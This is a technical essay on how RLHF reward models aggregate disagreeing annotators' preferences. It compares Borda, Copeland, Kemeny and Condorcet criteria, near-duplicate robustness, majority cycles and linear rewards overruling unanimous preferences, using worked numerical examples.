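The number of responses an annotator ranks between A and B is weak evidence of how strongly they prefer one to the other. That number depends on what else the developer happened to sample, and an annotator with a mild preference can easily have several in between. The rule also treats all steps in a ranking as equal, although the step from B to C may be trivial for one person and enormous for another.

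In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan tried to weigh following the majority against taking account of strength of preference. They judge a voting rule by how far it can be expected to erode the principle it violates. By that measure, majority rule did better than Borda. But plurality voting, which counts only first choices, did better than both, and few people would want to train a language model that way. The result depends heavily on treating losses under the two principles as comparable.

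A classic complaint about Borda's rule is that it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues note that a response with middling support everywhere can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. It can win even if nobody ranks it first. Suppose 50 annotators want a firm yes and 50 want a firm no. Both groups rank a balanced overview second, a rambling version of it third, and the opposite answer last. With four responses, points run from three for first place to zero for last. The two firm answers get 150 points each, the rambling overview gets 100, and the balanced overview wins with 200.

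A language model that learned from many such votes would tend to give overviews on contested questions. Some people would call that appropriate caution, and others would call it evasion. But the balanced overview only ties with each of the firm answers, 50–50, and its whole lead in this vote comes from beating the rambling overview. If the developer had not sampled the rambling overview, the other three responses would have tied.

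### How the choice of responses changes the winner

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* with five people who rank colours. Three rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Between blue and red alone, blue wins 3–2. Adding green makes red the Borda winner, by 7 points to 6, although everybody prefers red to green and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

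The proportions are the same as in the lending example. If annotators saw only A and B, A would get the higher reward, but B overtakes it once the sample includes refusals. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a defect because the refusal should not affect the choice between A and B. Maskin's argument implies that it should, because the refusal shows how far down the 40 annotators place A.

Neither view explains why the *number* of refusals should matter, but it does. Suppose that A, B and C make up shares a, b and c of the sampled responses, and count a response against itself as a tie. The scores are

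Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.6c

Borda(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + 1.0c

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.1(a + b) − 0.4c. Since the three shares add up to one, this equals 0.1 − 0.5c. A wins if refusals make up less than 20% of the sample, and B wins if they make up more. How the rest of the sample divides between A and B has no effect on which wins.

With one copy of each response, refusals are a third of the sample and B wins. Adding three paraphrases of A, which annotators judge exactly as they judge A, reduces refusals to a sixth of the sample and makes A win, with a reward of about 0.77 against 0.70 for B. A developer who added three paraphrases of B instead would also make A win, because they too would make refusals rarer.

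In practice, these shares depend mostly on the model that writes the responses. The comparisons will favour the overview if that model often refuses personal questions, and the recommendation if it seldom does. Halpern and colleagues expect repetition to be common, because a language model tends to give the same few answers to a prompt in many wordings. The number of wordings then reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as what people want.

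### Near-duplicates

Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman introduced the independence of clones condition. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under this condition, removing one clone should not affect whether a candidate outside the set wins, or whether one of the remaining clones wins. In *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, Nehring (2018) calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to minor variants and to options that are worse for everybody.

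By Tideman's definition, B and C are clones because no annotator ranks A between them. Yet one is an overview and the other a refusal, and all 100 annotators prefer the overview. The definition depends only on positions in rankings, so responses with little in common can be clones.

Procaccia and colleagues use a definition that fits text better. They represent each response as a point in space, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Two responses are near-duplicates if their points are close together, as when one adjective replaces a synonym. A fitting method is robust to near-duplicates if the following holds for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, however small. There is a distance ε > 0 such that, after the developer adds a new response y' within ε of an existing response y:

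- the rewards of y and y' differ by at most δ
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ

The condition requires both datasets to contain the true preference probabilities. Without this requirement it would be unreasonable, because new comparisons involving y' could also correct sampling errors in the old comparisons.

This condition is stronger than independence of clones, which concerns only the winner. It requires all the rewards to stay nearly the same, because the language model will later train on them.

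The standard Bradley–Terry fit fails the test, as the lending example already suggests. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with a case in which a single exact copy is enough. Their population has three types of annotator, making up 40%, 30% and 30%, who rank responses a, b and c in rotated orders and choose between them with some randomness. Overall, 64% prefer a to b, 64% prefer b to c, and 55% prefer c to a. Adding up each response's shares, with half a point for the comparison with itself, gives these totals:

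| Response | Total before copying c | Total after copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy of c is another opponent that b usually beats and a usually loses to, so the highest reward passes from a to b. No choice of ε could prevent this, because the copy is at distance zero from the original.

A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-duplicates remain a problem. Any cut-off for merging leaves some pairs just outside it, which still count as separate opponents in the fit.

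### A weighted loss

Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting each response in proportion to how distinctive it is. They choose a reference space S, meant to represent all possible responses, and assign each point in it to the nearest response in the sample. The weight w(y) is the fraction of S assigned to y. Responses in a crowded region split that region between them, so each gets a small weight.

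They illustrate this with a square with sides of length 1. Responses at three of the corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), close to the third, changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight falls to 0.025 and the new response gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, not much more than the third response had alone. The closer the new response is to the old one, the less the combined weight changes.

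The weighted loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

L(r) = −Σ w(y) w(y') P(y over y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

If all the weights are equal, the minimum is the same as for the standard loss with its penalty. In general, the fitted rewards rank responses by a weighted Borda score, Σ w(y') P(y over y'), so beating five paraphrases of one answer counts about as much as beating that answer once. Nehring had earlier proposed repairing Borda's rule by weighting the competing options unequally, but with weights that depend on the voters' preferences rather than, as here, on the positions of the texts.

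Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates if annotators' values change gradually across the space, meaning that for some constant K, no annotator's rewards for two responses differ by more than K times the distance between them. They go from the old dataset to the new one in three steps. First, they adjust the weights, which changes the loss only slightly. Then they split the original response's weight between that response and a perfect copy, which changes no rewards. Last, they let the copy's preference probabilities differ a little from the original's. The total change in any reward is at most a constant times the square root of the distance between the original and its near-duplicate. This constant depends on the responses already in the sample.

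They also tried the method on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and the same model played three types of annotator with different interests:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

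One dataset had 1,000 comparisons among the three topics. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, so about half of its descriptions were about eating. The researchers trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted loss, the average rewards were roughly the same in both.

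The experiment shows that the problem can occur outside a contrived proof, and that the remedy can work when the theorem's assumptions do not hold. The theorem assumes a known preference probability for every pair, but each description in the experiment appeared in only one comparison. However, the researchers designed both the annotators and the imbalance to produce the effect. They say that ordinary answers to the same request might be better balanced, and draw no conclusion about how often near-duplicates distort real training. They suggest grouping similar responses first, so that each group has enough comparisons, and testing other ways of setting the weights.

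The guarantee also depends on how the developer measures similarity. "You should lend the money" and "You should not lend the money" share nearly all their words, so an embedding might place them close together. Annotators' values would then change abruptly over a short distance, and K would have to be so large that the guarantee meant little. Halpern and colleagues observe that with this method, developers no longer have to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close.

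The choice of reference space also matters. In the main experiment, S was a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to any sensible description of Paris. The researchers repeated the test with a space closer to the actual responses, and romance came first in both datasets. This agreement is reassuring, but with another set of preferences, the two spaces might give different results.

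In the lending example, the weights replace the sample shares. If A, B and C each have a third of the space, paraphrases of A only split A's third, and B stays first. But the 20% threshold still applies. B gets the higher reward if refusals occupy 30% of the reference space, and A does if they occupy 10%. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so their share of the space depends on how the developer draws the boundaries.

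## Majority winners, cycles and the limits of a single score

In the lending example, response A beats both the overview and the refusal by 60 to 40. A response that beats every competitor is the majority winner, or Condorcet winner. A voting rule is Condorcet consistent if it ranks the majority winner first whenever there is one. Borda's rule is not Condorcet consistent, which is why a reward model fitted to the 100 annotators' choices puts B first.

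An answer can beat every alternative by majority vote even if few people like it best. Suppose 40 annotators want a firm yes, 40 want a firm no and 20 want a balanced overview, and everyone who wants a firm answer puts the overview second. The overview then beats each firm answer 60–40, although it is the first choice of only 20 annotators. Following majorities means siding with one camp against another in the lending example, but here it selects a compromise.

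The fit can rank a majority winner below first place, but not last. Such a response gets more than half the votes against each competitor, so its Borda score is above 0.5. The average score over the sampled responses is exactly 0.5, so at least one other response must score lower.

### Majority-vote labels

A developer can make A win by keeping only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the rewards. The fitted rewards then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. With every vote at 100–0, the average vote share that the fit has to match is the fraction of contests a response wins, which is all of them for A, half for B and none for C.

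Since A now wins every vote, only the small penalty on large rewards keeps the fitted rewards finite. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 and one label per pair, the rewards are about 1.76 for A, 0 for B and −1.76 for C. The gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C, although only 60 annotators prefer A to B and all 100 prefer B to C. The model therefore predicts an 85% chance that A is preferred to B, and the same chance that B is preferred to C.

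Xiao and colleagues prove that, when every annotator has ranked all the responses, a reward fitted to majority-vote labels always puts the majority winner first and ranks one response above another whenever every annotator prefers it. Majority-vote labels also keep A first however many refusals the developer samples, whereas under Borda's rule B overtakes A once refusals exceed 20% of the sample.

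The disadvantage is that a narrow win counts as much as a landslide. If 11 of the 60 annotators came to prefer B to A, B would beat A by 51 to 49, and the cleaned data would show B as everyone's choice.

### A majority cycle

Majority voting has a problem of its own, known as Condorcet's paradox. Take the same three responses and 99 annotators in three equal groups:

- 33 want a recommendation and would take an overview over a refusal, so they rank A over B over C.
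- 33 want an overview and would take a refusal over a recommendation, so they rank B over C over A.
- 33 want the model to stay out of it, but think that if it answers it should commit itself, so they rank C over A over B.

Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 66 to 33. This is a majority cycle, so none of the three is a majority winner.

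Each response gets 67% of the vote against one competitor and 33% against the other, an average of 50%. Equal rewards match that average, so the fitted model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%. Majority-vote labels don't help, because each response still wins one comparison and loses the other.

Because the three responses have equal rewards, their probabilities stay in the same proportions as in the base policy, at any optimisation strength β. The 99 annotators therefore have no influence on which of the three the model tends to give, and random choices would have produced the same rewards.

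No other set of rewards would satisfy every majority either. If A's reward is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's, but 66 of the 99 annotators prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied and the majority preferences contain no cycle, some set of rewards agrees with every majority.

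To see why, we can start with any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. Without a cycle, we never return to an earlier response, so we eventually reach one that nothing beats. We give it the highest reward, set it aside and repeat with the rest.

The lending example has no cycle, so a single score can agree with all three majorities, for example with rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The logistic loss still leads to a different order. With the three equal groups, the majorities form a cycle, so no single score can agree with all of them under any loss.

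### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem, the starting point of Maskin's defence of Borda, explains why a better voting rule can't avoid the difficulty altogether. Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more candidates can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
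- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the condition Maskin wants to weaken, that the group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders them.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

Head-to-head majority voting satisfies the last three conditions, but it doesn't produce a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle. Rewards are numbers, so they always produce a ranking (possibly with ties), and reward learning must give up another condition instead. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, shows that Borda's rule gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives and keeps the other conditions.

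In the lending example, suppose the 40 annotators who rank B over C over A decide that a recommendation is better than a refusal, and now rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A's Borda points rise from 120 to 160 while B's stay at 140, so A overtakes B. Copeland's rule ranks A first in both cases, but it satisfies Arrow's other conditions, so by his theorem it must violate this one elsewhere.

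Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, goes further and concludes that no unique voting rule can train a model through RLHF while treating every annotator equally. This claim is too strong, because Borda's rule and Copeland's rule both count every annotator's ranking in the same way. Arrow's theorem rules out combining equal treatment with *all* of the other conditions, and many people would give up independence of irrelevant alternatives before equal treatment.

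Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point to a theorem similar to Arrow's for rules that pick a single winner, so a developer who wants only the best response, and not a full ranking, faces a similar limit. They also note that Arrow's result prompted a huge literature on what is possible under weaker conditions.

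Some of this theory doesn't apply directly to reward models. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and often a full ballot from each voter. Annotators see only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses, and a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. Two familiar requirements for voting rules are that a candidate whom most voters rank first must win and that the rule must never produce a tie. Dai and Fleisig think neither has a clear equivalent for reward models. Both are about choosing one winner, which isn't a reward model's main purpose.

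Unanimity and Condorcet consistency can be restated to cover unseen responses and annotators drawn from a wider population. One restated version of Condorcet consistency requires y to get a higher reward than y' if annotators value y more on average, by more than some margin. This can conflict with majority preference. If 60 annotators value A above B by 1 point and 40 value B above A by 3, the average favours B by 0.6 points, even though A wins the vote.

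### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues estimated how often cycles occur among three responses by randomly drawing the share of annotators who hold each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle.

The chance grows quickly with the number of responses. Suppose at least three annotators each rank n responses completely at random. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is no lower than

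1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number that has to grow is the number of *responses*, not the number of annotators.

With three annotators, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, and the chance that none of these sets forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56%. With 300 responses, it falls to 0.3%. The chance of having no cycle at all is even lower, because responses from different sets can also form cycles.

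Nearly everyone prefers a fluent answer to gibberish, so real annotators don't rank at random. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks responses from the top down, picking each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The extension requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, however many responses there are.

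This extension is less worrying than it looks, because the cycles in the theorem come from chance differences between small groups of annotators and the population they are drawn from. Under the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks y above y' is y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A large enough population would therefore almost certainly have no cycle, unless some weights were equal.

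When rankings are completely random, cycles can persist in large populations, but the votes in them are close to 50–50, so a reward model that predicts 50% is nearly right. We can't learn much from either version about how often groups with settled preferences produce a cycle with 67% majorities.

A cycle can also be harmless if it lies below the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The fourth response has the highest Borda score, so the usual fit would rank it first. But under the same random-ranking assumptions, majority winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the chance that a majority winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

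There is little evidence from real data about how often cycles occur. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. But the candidates were models, and the voters were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output. The search covered every set of three measures out of six, and accuracy often conflicts with speed, so finding a cycle somewhere is not surprising. To measure cycles among people, researchers would need many annotators to judge every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt, but developers usually buy one label per pair.

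### When each pair has one annotator

Xiao and colleagues think that collecting only one label per pair explains why reward learning works so well in practice even though it isn't Condorcet consistent. They assume that every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label, though different annotators may label different pairs. Every vote is then 1–0, as if the developer had taken a majority vote, so the fitted rewards follow Copeland's rule and rank responses by how many comparisons they win. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward.

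But the majority in this theorem is a majority of one. Suppose that in the lending example a separate, randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. There are three possible results:

| Labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both B and C | 36% | A |
| B beats both A and C | 40% | B |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | 24% | Three-way tie |

A is the majority winner among all 100 annotators but comes first only 36% of the time, less often than B. If one annotator labels all three pairs, as when OpenAI's contractors ranked responses for InstructGPT, the rewards match that annotator's ranking, and A comes first 60% of the time.

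The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose the model treats a thousand similar requests about lending to relatives alike. About 600 of the labels on A and B will favour A, and about 400 will favour B. The total logistic loss is the same whether those labels come from one prompt or a thousand, so the fitted model again follows Borda's rule and ranks B first. The assumption therefore helps most if the model learns little from one prompt about another, but developers want it to generalise across prompts.

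Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour that comes from having one label per pair "largely incidental", since the cost of labelling is the reason there is only one. They suggest majority-vote labels for developers who can afford several annotators. They also show that unanimity can fail when each pair has only one label. In the tied case above, the only label on A and B favours A, yet the two get equal rewards.

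Halpern and colleagues observe that these methods have done well on tasks where annotators largely agree, which may be a simpler answer to the puzzle. If nearly everyone prefers the same response, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule will both usually rank it first.

### Richer representations

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) examines whether a more sophisticated reward model would cope better with disagreement. It splits the reward model into two parts, one that turns a response into an embedding and one that computes the reward from that embedding. Two responses with the same embedding must therefore get the same reward.

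Let p be the true preference probability for a pair, and let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't tell apart from it. The excess loss is how much worse the reward model does than a predictor that knows every p. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y')))]

Here the KL divergence compares two probabilities for the same yes-or-no outcome. The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as identical. The second, the agreement cost, comes from fitting a single score to preferences that no single score can represent.

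They illustrate this with a cycle like the one above, in which every majority is 67%. Suppose the embedding can't distinguish A from C. A gets 67% of the vote against B, and C gets 33%, so their average is 50%. This averaging hides the cycle, and equal rewards fit the averaged preferences perfectly. The agreement cost is therefore zero, but the embedding loss is about 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. An embedding that distinguishes all three responses has no embedding loss, but the cycle reappears and the lowest possible agreement cost is also about 0.057, so the richer embedding doesn't reduce the total.

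Dong and colleagues also ran tests on real preferences about jokes, types of sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the embeddings larger, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate size, and they conclude that the largest embeddings may not be the best.

That conclusion can't hold for the best possible fit. If a richer embedding keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes, the richer model can reproduce the poorer model's rewards, so its lowest achievable loss is no higher. An intermediate size can be best only for some other reason, such as a restriction on the rewards or an imperfect fit. The experiments also don't measure how often cycles occur, because preferences without a cycle can have an agreement cost, as in the lending example. But the decomposition shows that better embeddings can't make conflicting preferences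 fit a single score.

### Losses that imitate other voting rules

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes changing the loss instead. One of the voting rules it aims to reproduce is Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the lending example, ranking A over B over C contradicts 80 of the 300 choices, compared with 100 for B over A over C and 120 for B over C over A. Kemeny's rule therefore puts A first.

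Let m be the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The Soft Kemeny loss for one comparison is

σ(−m/τ)

where τ is a positive number that controls how sharp the loss is. If τ is small, the loss is close to 0 for a comparison in the right order and close to 1 for one in the wrong order, so the total roughly counts contradictions. The logistic loss differs because it keeps growing as a wrongly ordered pair moves further apart. It may therefore accept the wrong order for A and B in return for smaller errors elsewhere.

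The drawback of Soft Kemeny is that training may barely correct a pair that starts out badly misordered. Its slope is almost zero for any pair with a large gap in reward, whether the order is right or wrong.

The researchers also propose a Soft Copeland loss:

−tanh(k[σ(m/τ) − ½]) + (λ/2)m²

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, k controls how quickly it does so, and the last term keeps the gaps finite. The researchers prove that this loss favours the majority's choice when there is only one pair to fit, but with several pairs it doesn't generally reproduce Copeland's rule. Averaging over annotators multiplies the first part of the loss by the majority's lead, so a 90–10 vote counts for more than a 51–49 vote, whereas Copeland's rule counts them the same.

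The settings can reverse the result. If λ is large, the gaps stay small and tanh is nearly a straight line. The best rewards are then proportional to each response's total lead over its competitors. This is Borda's rule again, so B comes first in the lending example. If λ is very small and the loss is sharp, A comes first. A developer who wants Copeland's rule can get it more reliably by taking majority votes before fitting.

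An and colleagues tested the losses on invented preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the logistic loss often failed to rank the majority winner first, while Soft Kemeny always did. Soft Copeland usually did when the majorities were stable, but it was erratic near ties. The researchers did not train a language model, and they acknowledge that sampling noise and later policy optimisation could change the results.

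Making the reward model more flexible does not remove the need to change the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) study rewards computed from a response's position in an embedding space in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They prove that the logistic loss can still produce rewards that contradict majority preferences when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. This can happen with only three annotators, even when two of them have the same ranking.

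## When the reward must generalise: how unanimous preferences can be overruled

In the lending example, all 100 annotators prefer the overview to the refusal, and the fitted reward also ranks the overview higher. If the fit can set each response's reward separately, it always preserves a unanimous preference, because the response everyone prefers also has the higher Borda score. A real reward model can't set rewards separately, because they all depend on one set of parameters, so a change that raises one response's score moves other scores too. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that nobody has compared, but it can also make the model give the higher score to a response that every annotator likes less.

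### Rewards built from fixed features

The problem is easiest to see when the reward is a weighted sum of d features:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, y)

The features φ describe the response and stay fixed, and training chooses only the weights θ. A developer gets such a reward by freezing a language model's embedding and training a single new layer on top. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers also train the embedding, so the linear case is a simplification. Micha, Luise Ge and five co-authors gave the name "linear social choice" to the study of voting under this restriction. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, but with their own weights.

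A linear reward can't always produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them in one order and a negative weight in the reverse order, so the other four rankings are impossible, including any that puts the middle response first. With d features, a linear reward can rank up to d + 1 responses in any order, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of features, but a reward model has to score far more responses than that.

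### How a unanimous comparison loses

Suppose there are two features, how directly a response gives advice and how warm its tone is. Sixty annotators like directness and 40 dislike it, but all 100 like warmth. Each annotator cares as much about one step of warmth as about one step of directness, so their weights are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The developer collects three kinds of comparison across many prompts:

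| How the first response differs from the second | Prefer the first | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One step more direct, equally warm | 60% | 5,000 |
| Two steps more direct, one step warmer | 60% | 5,000 |
| Equally direct, one step warmer | 100% | 100 |

Without the 100 unanimous comparisons, the top row sets the weight on directness at about 0.41, the reward gap that predicts a 60–40 vote. In the middle row, two steps of directness add 0.81, which alone would predict a 69% majority. The actual majority is 60%, so the fit gives warmth a weight of −0.41 to cancel the excess.

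Warmth gets a negative weight even though nobody dislikes it. This happens because annotators report which response they prefer but not by how much, so the vote stays at 60–40 when the gap in directness doubles. A weighted sum can't level off in this way, so fitting it reduces the error by adjusting the weight on warmth, the only other feature.

The 100 unanimous comparisons push the weight on warmth back up, but any increase worsens the fit to the other 10,000. The best compromise is a weight of about 0.32 on directness and −0.18 on warmth. The reward model then predicts that 46% of annotators prefer the warmer of two equally direct responses, although all of them do. Training a language model against this reward would push it towards a colder tone. The weight on warmth would reach zero with about 200 unanimous comparisons and become positive with more.

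Halpern and colleagues describe the general mechanism as a competition over margins. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score above the other's by a suitable margin. When rewards share parameters, widening one gap changes others, so the fit prioritises the kinds of comparison that affect the total loss most, which are the common ones and those where the responses' features differ greatly. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits the budget, because with large weights the model would confidently mispredict the preferences of every annotator on the losing side.

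### The impossibility theorem

A unanimous preference can be overruled even when comparisons that express it are as common as any other kind. Let ℓ(t) be the loss on a comparison where the rejected response's reward exceeds the chosen one's by t. Micha and colleagues consider every loss that is lower than ℓ(0) for some t and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The logistic loss and most of its common alternatives meet these conditions. For any such loss, they prove that there are features, responses and annotators for which the fitted linear reward reverses a unanimous preference, even though every annotator has compared every pair.

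The construction starts with three responses, whose features are (2, 1) for a, (1, 1) for b and (0, 0) for c. A majority ranks a over b over c, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Each response also has a near-copy. The copies a′ and b′ have slightly less of the first feature than the originals, while c′, with features (−ε, δε), has slightly less of the first and slightly more of the second. All annotators prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about the other 14 pairs.

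As ε shrinks, c and c′ become so alike that the order of their rewards hardly affects the loss. The weights then depend almost entirely on the disputed pairs, which favour the first feature, so c scores higher than c′. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.42 and 0.09. The reward is 0 for c and −0.04 for c′. (The printed proof gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would rank c above c′. Weights of 1 and 4 produce the ranking it needs.)

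The same case shows that the fitted reward can contradict the majority even when another linear reward, the one with the majority's own weights, agrees with most annotators on every pair.

Replacing each vote with the majority's choice solves only this second problem. If some linear reward agrees with every majority, fitting a reward to the majority-vote labels will find the same ranking. But Micha and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting, any rule that uses only which response each majority prefers, and not the size of the majority, must sometimes violate unanimity. Majority-vote labels don't cause this problem when each response has its own reward.

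The proof uses nine responses and four features. Eight responses have a single feature set to 1 or −1 and the rest at zero. The ninth, c*, has all four features at 1/5 and beats each of the others by majority vote. No linear reward can rank c* first, because one of the eight responses has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, while the reward of c* is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always smaller. So a rule that uses only majorities must rank some response above c*. Whichever response that is, there is a group of five annotators with the same majorities who all prefer c* to it. The rule produces the same ranking for that group, and so overrules their unanimous preference.

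### Leximax Copeland

Micha and colleagues propose a rule that avoids both failures, which they call leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It adapts Copeland's rule by building a ranking from the top:

1. Consider only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
2. Put first the response with the most majority wins among those that can come first in such a ranking.
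3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

The developer can score new responses with the weights that produce the ranking. The rule is designed to preserve unanimous preferences. If a linear reward can agree with the majority on every pair of responses, the rule returns the ranking that reward produces. If more than half of the annotators rank a response first, the rule also ranks it first. A response in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up in their own ranking.

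These guarantees require the developer to know, for every pair of responses, which one the majority prefers and whether the preference is unanimous, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The number of optimisation problems to solve can also grow with the square of the number of responses. Like Copeland's rule, leximax Copeland ignores the size of each majority, and it can produce the same ranking for two groups of annotators when their votes are counted separately but a different one when the votes are pooled.

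It also depends on annotators' rankings coming from weighted sums of the features. If they don't, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns nothing.

### Larger models and balanced data

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve this problem, because Hollender and Kraiczy's result that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can contradict majorities also applies to unanimous preferences. In their construction, two-thirds of the annotators care only about one feature and the rest only about the other. In every pair of responses but one, each response is better on one feature and worse on the other. The best-fitting polynomial is close to −φ₁ − φ₂, which falls when either feature rises. In the remaining pair, the response that is slightly better on both features, which every annotator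 prefers, therefore gets the lower reward.

The number of responses in the construction grows with the degree. Eight are enough to make polynomials of degree 2 fail, and 112 are enough for degree 10. A developer could therefore avoid failure in any one of these cases by using a larger model, but the larger model would fail in another case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

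Hollender and Kraiczy then keep the linear reward and change the data. A linear reward depends only on differences between responses' features, so each comparison can be seen as an arrow from one response to the other. The arrow's direction determines which annotators prefer the response at its tip, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. They prove that if the arrows cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference. The theorem holds for the logistic loss and many others, as long as at least two annotators have weights pointing in different directions.

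With such data, if the overall size of the weights θ is fixed, each annotator's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's own weights, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose θ gives a low score to a direction that everyone likes. Adding some of that direction to θ, then rescaling θ to its original size, can reduce its angle to every annotator's weights at once. This lowers every annotator's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

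Dong and colleagues cite this work as showing that a reweighted loss can make the reward respect both unanimous and majority preferences. The current version of the paper proves this only for unanimous preferences, and shows that the fitted reward can still contradict majorities even with perfectly balanced data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that contradicting majorities is a defect. If annotators fall into two camps, a rule that follows majorities must switch from one camp's weights to the other's as the split passes 50–50, and many developers would prefer something in between.

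A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is much harder in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and some directions may not match any pair of responses that a person or model would write. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking which directions dominate the data, then reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. They don't yet know how many comparisons a developer would need.

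### How much this matters in practice

One objection is that large groups are almost never unanimous. Even if each annotator had only a 1% chance of clicking the wrong button, 100 annotators who all held the same view would vote unanimously only 37% of the time. Small groups often disagree too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. On only 27.6% of pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other, so all four agreed on at most 27.6%.

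Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely, but reply that it is the strongest signal of consensus annotators could give, and that every standard voting rule follows it. The test is very weak, since it applies only when every annotator agrees. The failure can also occur without perfect agreement. In the example with directness and warmth, if one of the 100 annotators disliked warmth, the push towards a positive weight would be weaker and the model would still overrule the other 99.

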